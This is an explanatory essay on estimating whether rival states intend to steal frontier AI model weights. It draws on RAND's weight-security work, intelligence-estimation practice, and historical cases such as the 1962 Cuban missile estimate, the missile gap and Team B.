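# Judging whether rival states intend to steal frontier AI model weights

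## Model weights, theft, and what an estimate of intention is

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A company that trains a large language model starts with a fixed structure, called the architecture, and billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. Training software feeds huge quantities of text through the structure, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. The final numbers are the weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

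Frontier models are those at or near the most capable level of their time, and only a few companies build them. A model that helps its user find flaws in software will do the same for a foreign army or intelligence service, so governments and companies have begun to treat theft of weights by a state as a danger to national security as well as a commercial loss. Protecting weights is expensive and slows research, and how much protection is justified depends partly on whether a particular state intends to steal them. Judging this means estimating what people in another government want, have ordered or have decided, most of which they keep secret. Intelligence services have made similar estimates for decades, mostly about missiles and invasions, with a mixed record.

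### Why a copy is worth having

The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights, and it prioritised them over other parts of an AI system largely for economic reasons. The weights are the product of everything a developer spends on computing, data and better algorithms. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for it to write more than eleven trillion words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. These figures are now old, but a gap that wide explains why weights are attractive to steal.

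The developer also loses control over how the model is used once someone else has a copy. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone running the model on their own machines. It can't get the file back either. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

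According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, without which the weights are a meaningless list of numbers. RAND thinks the architecture is easier to get, because many employees have to know it, an engineer could leave with it memorized, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs software and skilled staff, which RAND doesn't list, because a file of several terabytes has to run across many chips at once and somebody has to write or adapt the programs that coordinate them. This is a modest obstacle for a state with its own AI industry, but it could be the hardest part for a state without one.

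The computing power needed to run a stolen model depends on its use. A modest cluster would be enough for a small cyber unit to use the model or for researchers to study how it works, but offering it to a whole economy takes data centres. The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to train the next model.

### What else a state might want

A state might target a foreign AI company for things other than its weights, and signs of interest in those are weak evidence of interest in the weights. A government whose own researchers are nearly level with the company's may care more about training methods, because methods help with every later model and stolen weights give it only one. It may want people, whom it can often hire. If its companies lack advanced chips, buying or smuggling chips comes first, because stolen weights are of limited use without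 them. It can collect a model's outputs, as some developers do for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and so copies part of its ability without access to the weights. Or it may want to corrupt a model, or be able to shut it down in a crisis.

Sabotage can be hard for an analyst to distinguish from theft because both can begin with the same break-in. An intruder who reaches the servers that hold the weights may intend to copy or alter them, and the logs may look alike until the intruder does one or the other.

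### Capability, opportunity and intention

Capability is what a state can do. Opportunity is the opening it has at a given moment, such as a badly guarded server or an employee with debts. Intention is what its decision-makers want, have ordered or have decided to do. RAND's five security levels rank a company's defences by how strong an attacker they could withstand. The levels concern capability and opportunity, and a company could stay at the lowest one for years without any state trying to steal from it.

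Intention is the hardest of the three to see and the quickest to change. Building a first-rate hacking service takes many years and leaves evidence such as budgets and buildings, whereas a leader can order an operation in one meeting and cancel it in the next. Analysts who give up on judging intention sometimes write a worst-case estimate, which assumes that the rival will do the most harmful thing it can. This can be sensible for planning defences, but it estimates the rival's capability rather than its intention.

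Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, drew a useful distinction in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He imagined an officer briefing his superiors on an aerial photograph. The officer's first statement, that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, is close to plain fact. The second, that it is almost certainly a military airfield, is an inference about something already true or false. The third is that the owners will probably lengthen the runway, which perhaps nobody can know, because the owners may not have decided yet.

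Whether a foreign intelligence service has a written request for model weights is like the question of the airfield's purpose, in that somebody knows the answer. Whether its government will try to steal weights within two years may be like the question about the runway, which nobody can answer yet. It therefore helps to break intention into four steps, each of which leaves its own traces.

| Step | What has happened on the rival's side | Traces it may leave | What else could explain them |
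|---|---|---|---|
| General wish | Leaders want to match or pass foreign frontier models | Speeches, plans, budgets | Almost any state with an AI industry wants this, and lawful means may satisfy it |
| Collection requirement | An official has asked the intelligence service in writing to obtain weights | Internal documents, defectors' accounts, the questions that case officers put to their agents | Such lists can be long, and an item may have low priority |
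| Decision to run an operation | Someone with authority has approved a target, the money and the risk | Intercepted orders, new teams, research into particular employees or networks | Planners may be preparing an option that nobody will use |
| The operation | Hackers or agents are going after the weights | Intrusions, approaches to staff, large unexplained data transfers | The intruders may be criminals, or may want source code or customer records |

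A state's wish to have the weights is the easiest step to observe but the least informative. A decision to steal them would be much more informative, but it is the step a competent intelligence service hides best. The steps also don't always come in order. A contractor might break into an AI company on his own initiative and offer the stolen weights to his government afterwards. The leadership would not have decided on that theft, so an analyst who inferred its intention from the theft would be wrong.

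### How a National Intelligence Estimate is made

In the United States, the most formal answer to a question about a rival's intentions is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the intelligence agencies. They write a Special NIE quickly when a matter is urgent. NIEs date from late 1950, when a new CIA director rebuilt the agency's analytical side after it had failed to foresee the North Korean invasion of the South. In the posthumous collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, Kent (1994) defines the work bluntly: "Estimating is what you do when you do not know."

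*The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) describes the modern procedure for producing an estimate. A senior official or Congress requests one, or the National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that runs the process, starts one itself. A council officer writes terms of reference, which set the questions, and sends them to the agencies for comment. An analyst drafts the text. Agency representatives then go through it line by line, in sessions that can last for days, while the people who collected the intelligence vouch for their sources or withdraw them. The agency heads approve the final version, which goes to the president.

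An agency that disagrees can put its dissent in the text. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an estimate takes two to three weeks on a fast track and two months or more on a long one. The Iran estimate took seventeen months.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that NIEs deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare US and foreign capabilities. They therefore largely leave out a private company's security, which is half of the rival's opportunity to steal weights. The process for producing NIEs has also weakened somewhat. *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quoted officials who said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council. The CIA replied that it "participates fully". If the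 officials are right, a joint estimate on AI espionage would suffer more than most, because evidence of a requirement or a decision tends to come from human sources, whom the CIA recruits.

### Wording probability and confidence

In March 1951 the agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

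Kent and his colleague Max Foster made a table matching words to numerical odds. They began with eleven grades, decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. These ran from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent), with "probable" at 75 percent, give or take 12 points. They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted it used without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

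Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that artificial definitions give words a false precision. He granted them one point, that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported survey results that partly support Kent. Respondents broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many of the other expressions.

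Kent never got his table adopted, but something like it is now official. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US agencies, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of these sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
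| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands are so wide that "unlikely" covers both a one-in-five chance and a nearly even one, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to rebuild its data centre. Analysts also follow the rule loosely. A former analyst recalled in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework.

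An analyst's confidence is a judgment of how good the grounds for an estimate are, separate from how likely the event is. The Iran estimate used "high confidence" for judgments that rest on high-quality information or on an issue that permits a solid answer, "moderate" for credible but thinly corroborated reporting, and "low" for fragmentary or doubtful sources. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. So an analyst might write: "State B has probably issued a requirement for model weights. Our confidence in this is low, because it rests on one defector who left two years ago." ODNI's directive did not define the confidence levels and, according to the National Intelligence University, agencies have applied them inconsistently.

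### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival values, fears and calculates as the analyst or the analyst's government would. The CIA has described it as "expecting leaders in other countries to act like us". Suppose an analyst in State A reasons that no sane government would risk sanctions for a model that will be out of date in a year, and concludes that State B will not steal the weights. But State B's leaders may think a year at the frontier is worth a great deal, or may expect to be sanctioned whatever they do.

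Knowing a country well only partly protects analysts from misjudging its intentions. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst and teacher. Davis thought that experts usually do understand foreign leaders, but go wrong when they fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever would make sense to an American-trained rationalist. In 1973 the CIA's analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising, but they believed that a shrewd ruler would not start a war he was sure to lose, and that Egypt needed years to rebuild its air force before going to war. President Sadat had planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles, and his government had encouraged the belief about the air force. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had known for hours that the war was under way when he received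 the assessment that it was unlikely.

The opposite error is to treat the rival as wholly alien or hostile and read every act as part of a plan. An analyst who does this sees theft when a foreign laboratory hires an engineer and deception when it publishes research, and overlooks ordinary motives such as profit, prestige or a manager's wish to please a superior. The Iran estimate guards against this error by stating in its scope note that it "does not assume that Iran intends to acquire nuclear weapons".

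Mirror-imaging often makes analysts complacent and its opposite often makes them alarmed, but either can have the other effect. An analyst whose own service would steal a rival's weights at the first chance may mirror-image by assuming that every other service would too, and so become alarmed. An analyst who thinks of the rival as a backward tyranny with no feel for technology may dismiss a real threat. ODNI's procedural remedy is for analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on, set out plausible alternative hypotheses, and name the signs that would change their minds.

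Most of the available evidence fits either answer, and no procedure removes this difficulty. A state with no plan to steal weights still makes speeches about AI, recruits engineers abroad and breaks into foreign networks for other reasons, while a state with a plan conceals it and so may look much the same. The judgment then depends largely on what the analyst already believes about the rival and how much proof the analyst demands. Analysts who demand little will find intentions that are absent, as happened with Iraqi weapons in 2002, when they relied on the assumption that the weapons existed. Demanding a lot of proof leads analysts to miss real intentions. The supervisor of the Arab-Israeli analysts in 1973 told Davis that his team had decided to wait for one more sign before raising the alarm, and when it came they waited for another, until the war had started.

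Kent himself made the second kind of mistake in September 1962, when his board issued a Special NIE arguing that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba.

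## Cuba, 1962: the estimate that the Soviets would not send missiles

Soviet ships began to reach Cuba in unusual numbers in late July 1962. Fidel Castro's Communist government had beaten a US-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before, and Moscow had been arming it since 1960. On 29 August a U-2, an American spy plane, photographed launch sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile. The State Department's intelligence chief asked for a Special NIE on the build-up the same day. Kent's board wrote it, and the heads of the agencies approved it without dissent on 19 September. The first Soviet ballistic missiles had probably reached Cuba a few days earlier.

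### The reasoning

The cargo that analysts could identify improved Cuba's defences against aircraft and seaborne landings. From this, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. It also judged that Soviet leaders "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke the invasion they wanted to prevent.

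They thought the Soviets might also send light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles, depending heavily on how Moscow judged the chance of an American military response. They treated medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba, differently. Their fuller argument survives in extracts in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a reconstruction that CIA officer Richard Lehman (1962) wrote for the agency's director that November.

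The analysts recognized that Moscow had few missiles able to hit the United States from Soviet soil, and that missiles in Cuba would help make up the shortage. But as far as they knew, it had never stationed such weapons abroad, even in its Eastern European satellite states, and doing so would mean accepting far more risk than before. They wrote that Soviet leaders might value defying the United States "if they could get away with it" but would "almost certainly" expect a dangerous reaction.

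The analysts correctly saw that the estimate depended on what Soviet leaders thought the United States would do. But they offered almost no evidence about this, and assumed what most people in Washington would have assumed.

The analysts were also wrong about the timing. They thought Soviet leaders were "probably still uncertain" about their plans for Cuba, whereas Lehman judged that Moscow must have decided by the spring. In Kent's example of the aerial photograph, somebody already knows the purpose of the airfield. The Soviet decision was that kind of question, but the analysts treated it like whether the runway would be lengthened. The timing error weakened their argument about risk. They noted that Moscow was "well aware" that offensive weapons in Cuba had become a major political issue. That was true in September, after President Kennedy had publicly distinguished offensive from defensive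 weapons, but it is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders understood in the spring.

### Reports, flights and dates

Kent (1964) reports in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that people inside Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed them and found eight that seemed to relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or perhaps three of the eight should have "stopped the clock", but none of those had reached Washington by 19 September.

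The analysts had good reason to distrust this kind of report. In the CIA's files from before 1962, Lehman found 211 reports of missiles or related activity in Cuba, all of them false or mistaken. Refugees had described missiles before the Soviet Union sent Cuba any weapons. Between the end of May and early October 1962, photo-interpreters checked 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that they couldn't link to air-defence or coastal weapons, and photographs disproved all three.

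Lehman's dates also make it possible to compare events in Cuba with what Washington knew.

| 1962 | In Cuba | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Soviet planners probably survey the island | Analysts have one intercepted personal message, to a Russian who had worked at a missile test range, and leave it out of their reports |
| 29 August | Minor construction begins at one future missile site | U-2 photographs show SA-2 sites |
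| 7–15 September | The first ballistic missiles probably land | The White House keeps new U-2 flights away from SA-2 sites |
| 12 September | An observer in Havana sees a convoy with long, canvas-covered objects | The report circulates on 21 September |
| 17 September | An observer sees a convoy heading for San Cristóbal, in the west | The report arrives on 27 September |
| 19 September | Soviet crews are moving equipment to the sites | The agencies approve the estimate |
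| 1–3 October | Work continues | Analysts mark San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site |

Cameras could not have photographed missile equipment at San Cristóbal before about 17 September, and observers' reports took about ten days to get out of Cuba. Washington would therefore have had much the same intelligence on 19 September whether or not the missiles were coming. The absence of sightings was very weak evidence against them, so the estimate rested almost entirely on the argument about Soviet caution.

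Gathering better evidence had meanwhile become harder. One U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin on 30 August, and another had gone down over China on 8 September. White House officials didn't want a third incident, so the four flights they approved on 10 September avoided the areas with SA-2s. Cloud delayed the last flight until 7 October.

The two convoy reports finally led to a U-2 flight over the right place. Major Richard Heyser began his crossing at 7.37 on the morning of 14 October, flying almost due north some 60 miles west of Havana, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972). He departed from the planned track, but his path happened to cross it over San Cristóbal. Photo-interpreters found a probable medium-range missile site on the evening of the 15th, and the CIA briefed Kennedy the next morning. Analysts later identified nine sites with four launchers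 each. Moscow said it had delivered 42 missiles.

### McCone's dissent

The CIA's director, John McCone, had expected missiles all along. He spent most of September on holiday on the French Riviera and argued with his analysts by cable. On 10 September he wrote that he found it hard to explain such expensive defences in Cuba, and that their purpose might be to hide "some offensive capability", such as medium-range missiles, until Soviet crews had installed it. The CIA's file of the cables includes a further reason for suspicion, which is that such costly security and secrecy made little sense for a government that let refugees leave and foreigners visit legally.

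According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, the analysts considered this and replied that the Soviet Union would not risk provoking an American military reaction. McCone answered on 20 September that an offensive base would strengthen Moscow's bargaining position in every other dispute, and that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get one.

McCone was right, but the SA-2 sites were weaker evidence than his reputation suggests. Moscow had agreed to equip Indonesia with 14 of them and was supplying the same missile to Egypt and Iraq, without basing ballistic missiles in any of these countries. The CIA had confirmed 12 sites in Cuba by mid-September, and a Soviet client could evidently get that many without hosting ballistic missiles. McCone had raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August, before anyone had photographed an SA-2 site in Cuba, so the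 sites can't have been what first persuaded him. He also expected the ballistic missiles to follow once the air defences were complete, but Soviet crews worked on both at once.

McCone's better arguments were about motive. At the August meeting he noted that Moscow could justify missiles in Cuba by pointing to American ones in Italy and Turkey. He considered what the Soviet Union would gain from a missile base, while the analysts had asked about the drawbacks. The secrecy also gave his view some support, since Lehman records that Soviet ships were observing even stricter security than usual for arms deliveries. McCone pressed for frequent reconnaissance flights to settle the question.

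How much to learn from McCone's dissent is disputed. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) cites one scholarly study that found no general lesson in it. That view has some merit, because one correct hunch can't show how often the same person's hunches are wrong. McCone's first cable that September had predicted short-range, portable missiles.

### Kent's defence

Kent thought that the analysts had handled the evidence properly. They had no direct information, so they relied on precedent, and the Soviet leadership had been cautious in every earlier crisis of the Cold War. They also reasoned that Americans were furious about a Communist Cuba and that Moscow must know it. Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative" to the question of whether Moscow would run so great a risk "in Cuba of all places".

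Kent said that an analyst can usually predict a foreign leader who is sane, has to consult others, understands his country's traditional interests and is well informed. When one of these conditions fails, the leader may "zig" in a way that looks suicidal, and no method will predict it. Kent said his analysts misjudged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He found some vindication in the outcome, since the Americans reacted as his analysts had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

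This does little to excuse the estimate, because the analysts had to predict how Khrushchev would judge the American mood, and judging it correctly themselves was not enough. The precedents were also weaker than Kent allowed. Lehman points out that during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands that August, six submarines with Soviet crews had gone on war patrol under nominal Indonesian command. The risk was far smaller than in Cuba, but Moscow had just shown that it would accept some danger of fighting an American ally. Lehman also faults the analysts for giving too little weight to the speed of the Cuban build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet troops were manning the new sites.

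Kent's essay is more persuasive in rejecting the alternatives that critics had urged on him. One was the worst-case estimate. Kent argued that writing one protects an analyst from congressional investigators, but that his readers will either tire of the warnings and ignore a real one, or be frightened into a drastically wrong decision. He added that the evidence available before 19 September would not have supported such an estimate anyway.

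The objection is sound, but the analysts had other options besides a worst-case estimate. They had written that the possibility of missiles "must be examined carefully". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the failure in a report included in the CIA's document collection *The Aftermath*. The Board observed that this caution appeared in the body of the text but not in the conclusions, which are what busy officials read. Moving it there would have been easy and would not have alarmed anyone.

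Kent was equally doubtful about red teams, groups of analysts who play the enemy's leaders. He described one intelligence service that had staffed a mock Kremlin with its own officers and some former Communists. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no Soviet leader would have taken seriously. The story shows that knowing Marxism is different from knowing the Soviet leaders, but it is only one anecdote about a badly recruited team. Kent preferred to rely on his Soviet specialists, who had been wrong about the missiles in Cuba.

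### The missing inquiry

The advisory board reported to Kennedy in February 1963 and was much harsher than Kent. It blamed thin intelligence coverage of Cuba, analysts' rigid belief that Moscow would not take the risk, and their unimaginative reading of the signs they had. It listed 35 such signs, compared with the inspector general's eight. The lists differ partly because the board included indirect evidence, such as the arrival of senior Soviet officers specialising in long-range and strategic forces, and partly because its list runs into October. Its members admitted that they chose the signs from a mass of reports with the benefit of hindsight.

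McCone told Kennedy that only eight of about 3,500 reports had proved reasonably valid. He defended his agency's performance overall but conceded that analysts had been so sure the Soviets would avoid a confrontation that they "were inclined to dismiss" what contrary evidence there was.

That summer three consultants examined the Cuban estimates at McCone's request. In his cover note to the *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process*, Lyman Kirkpatrick (1963) complained that the consultants were too close to Kent's board, but their diagnosis is the most useful of the period. They wrote that a rival can surprise analysts because his habits have changed, because he acts irrationally, or because he is behaving in character but working from different information. They thought the last explanation fitted Cuba. They accepted that Soviet leaders were cautious, and took Khrushchev's careful conduct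 once the crisis broke as confirmation, but they thought he had judged the risk to be lower than Washington did.

They also found a flaw in how the estimates judged what Moscow stood to gain. Until early September the estimates had held that missiles in Cuba would add little to Soviet strength, because long-range missiles in the Soviet Union already covered the same targets. American analysts had cut their count of those missiles months earlier. The September estimate acknowledged that Moscow might see advantages in putting missiles in Cuba, but the analysts did not ask whether larger gains might justify a larger risk, and they did not tell readers that the judgment had changed. One of the consultants missed the change while reading the estimates in order.

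Smith, writing in the CIA's journal, blames the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro's revolution. Nothing in Kent's essay suggests that anyone tested it. Kent had resented advice to see the world through Soviet eyes, comparing it to telling pastry cooks about wheat flour. In Smith's view, Kent's analysts had nevertheless imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who followed American public opinion. Smith suggests that examining the assumption might have led Washington to tell Moscow explicitly how it felt, though he concedes that it might not have changed the prediction.

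The political scientist Jonathan Renshon took up the problem in a 2009 article on mirrored attitudes to risk. An attitude to risk is different from a belief about how large the risk is. A reckless leader may go ahead despite seeing the danger, while a cautious one may go ahead because he doesn't see it. The two look alike from outside until the danger becomes plain and the cautious leader retreats. Khrushchev did retreat, which favours the consultants' account, although a reckless leader may also retreat once he has lost.

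The consultants doubted that it would have been easy to investigate Khrushchev's view of the risk in 1962. They had reason to believe that Kent's office did not receive everything that other parts of the intelligence community knew about how Soviet intelligence worked. At the end of his essay, Kent wondered whether the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the American mood accurately and the Kremlin had ignored him because it trusted stolen documents more than diplomats' reports. He suggested questioning recent defectors again about how information reached Soviet leaders, though he thought this was unlikely to reveal much.

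### Khrushchev's motives

Some Soviet evidence became available in the 1990s. Garthoff (1995), in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, introduced 21 papers, including cables from the Soviet ambassador in Havana, and described them as "some contribution" to understanding the crisis. Smith's account of Khrushchev's motives, which relies on *We Now Know*, a 1997 history by John Lewis Gaddis, confirms part of the estimate. Khrushchev was very concerned about losing Cuba to an American invasion, and the strategic value of the missiles seems to have been a secondary motive. The analysts had therefore identified his main purpose correctly but wrongly concluded that he would not send missiles.

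Kent's analysts had assumed that missiles would provoke an American attack on Cuba instead of deterring one. Khrushchev thought that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were operational, even after discovering them. Kent admitted that his analysts had not followed their own argument about deterrence to this conclusion.

The same history contradicts the guesses that Americans made soon after the crisis. Kent speculated that Moscow had seen weakness in the American response to the Bay of Pigs and the Berlin Wall, and the consultants thought along similar lines. According to Smith's reading of Gaddis, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. Even people who had recognised that the analysis was missing the rival's view of the United States guessed that view wrongly.

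Roughly, a leader takes a dangerous step when G > p × L, where G is what he expects to gain, L is what he would lose if the other side reacted, and p is the probability of that reaction, all as he judges them. A cautious leader will want G to exceed p × L by a wide margin. In 1962 the analysts mistakenly attributed Washington's high estimate of p to Khrushchev. His own estimate was lower because he expected to finish installing the missiles in secret and expected them to deter an attack afterwards.

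An analyst judging whether a state will steal model weights faces the same problem. The values that matter are the rival leaders' own estimates of how likely the victim is to notice and how its government would respond. The analyst needs separate evidence for these, such as what the leaders have heard from their intelligence services and what happened to them after earlier thefts. Without such evidence, any value the analyst uses is an assumption, and the estimate should label it as one.

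## Soviet forces, 1957 to 1990: estimates that erred in both directions

One wrong estimate on Cuba can't show whether its analysts were habitually too trusting. The American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces are better evidence, because the agencies made them almost every year for three decades and later learned most of the true figures. The forecasts mainly concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. How many missiles a government will have in ten years depends largely on how many its leaders want, so the forecasts also show what American analysts thought Soviet leaders were trying to achieve.

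### The missile gap

Between 1954 and early 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* calls the American reaction "somewhat panicked" and compares forecast and actual launcher numbers for the years that followed.

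| Date of forecast | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

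During the missile gap years the agencies had little evidence and disagreed about what it meant. Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into problems, while Air Force intelligence thought the missile worked and Moscow was already deploying it. As late as June 1961 the Air Force expected up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Satellite photographs settled the argument during 1961. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile and had deployed only a handful of the bulky first model.

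Garthoff blames the error on poor information and on a habit of assuming the worst, which analysts considered prudent. In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its own record, in a paper that Garthoff reprints, and added that the agencies had taken seriously Khrushchev's bluff that his factories would turn out ICBMs "like sausages".

### Too few missiles, then too many new ones

From 1963 to 1968 the agencies forecast fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. They counted existing missiles accurately then but misjudged what Moscow would do next. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. In their 1965 forecast they assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

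A few hundred well-protected missiles would have been enough to deter an attack. But the United States, which also said it mainly wanted to deter, was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the analysts didn't expect Moscow to want as many. Critics later blamed mirror-imaging, and the analysts had attributed American deterrence theory to Moscow. But they would have come closer to the truth by assuming that Soviet leaders would do what American leaders were doing.

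Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, better explains the errors about shorter-range weapons. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. American officials cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, and in 1963 the analysts admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for the shorter-range ones and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging. But the Soviet Union needed those weapons to reach American nuclear forces close to its borders. Mirror-imaging also led to overestimates. In 1954 analysts expected a Soviet fleet of 850 aerial tankers by 1959, because American planners would have wanted tankers to extend their bombers' range. The Soviet Union acquired about 70.

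By the early 1970s arms control had capped the number of launchers, so the main question became how quickly Moscow would replace old weapons. According to the 1989 reviewers, every NIE from 1974 to 1986 overestimated the pace, even in the projections that assumed a low Soviet effort. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent. Of 17 weapon systems forecast since 1970, the agencies expected ten too early and one too late. The agencies had based their deployment rates on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, which the Soviet Union never came close to repeating.

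Some forecasts were right by luck. In the mid-1970s the agencies' range for total Soviet warheads included the true figure only because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected too many new missiles and about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets installed.

CIA analysts noticed the problem with modernisation in 1982. Each forecast weapon looked plausible by itself, but together they would have required a huge increase in Soviet spending, and the analysts couldn't tell which to remove. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining this to readers, but the other participants didn't accept it.

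### Team B

In the mid-1970s several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the panel that had reviewed the Cuba failure, thought the NIEs were too complacent about the Soviet Union. They proposed that outsiders study the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two outside groups studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third studied Soviet aims and became famous as Team B.

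Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. The other members were Professor William Van Cleave, the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the US arms control agency. The members wrote in their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. They also admitted that twelve weeks was too little time. The Senate Intelligence Committee later objected that the team represented one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort criticising old NIEs instead of writing alternatives to the current one.

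Team B's main charge was that the NIEs engaged in mirror-imaging, attributing American aims to Soviet leaders. American intelligence relied on satellites and listening posts, which supplied good data about weapons but very little about their purpose. Analysts had to assume a purpose to interpret the weapons, and Team B argued that they unconsciously assumed an American one. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted only to deter it. Team B thought Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and were seeking enough superiority to pressure the West without one.

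The team based this view on Russia's long history of expansion, Soviet military writing, leaders' speeches to domestic audiences, and the weapons themselves. It also cited the Soviet civil defence programme and heavily protected command posts, which it thought unnecessary for a country that only wanted to deter attack.

Team B held that Soviet leaders had to mean what they told their own people, and that anything different they told Westerners was meant to influence foreign opinion. It accepted that Soviet leaders had been cautious in crises, but attributed this to military weakness and expected them to grow bolder as they grew stronger. The team therefore counted aggressive statements as support for its conclusion but did not count conciliatory statements or cautious acts against it.

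Most of Team B's specific predictions failed. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It worried that Moscow would convert its mobile SS-20 missiles into ICBMs, but it never did. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was limiting Soviet strategic forces, but Moscow had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years. CIA analysts calculated that even if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities and sheltered everyone else, a nuclear war would kill 15 million of its people immediately.

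Team B's picture of growing Soviet confidence also looks doubtful. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* cites the historian Mark Kramer's finding that transcripts of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, were "full of apprehensive comments" about Soviet relative power as early as 1980. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE were wrong. He had worked on NIEs himself, so he was not neutral, but the numbers support his conclusion. He concedes that we may never fully know what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war, but he knows of no evidence that they ever felt confident of surviving and winning one.

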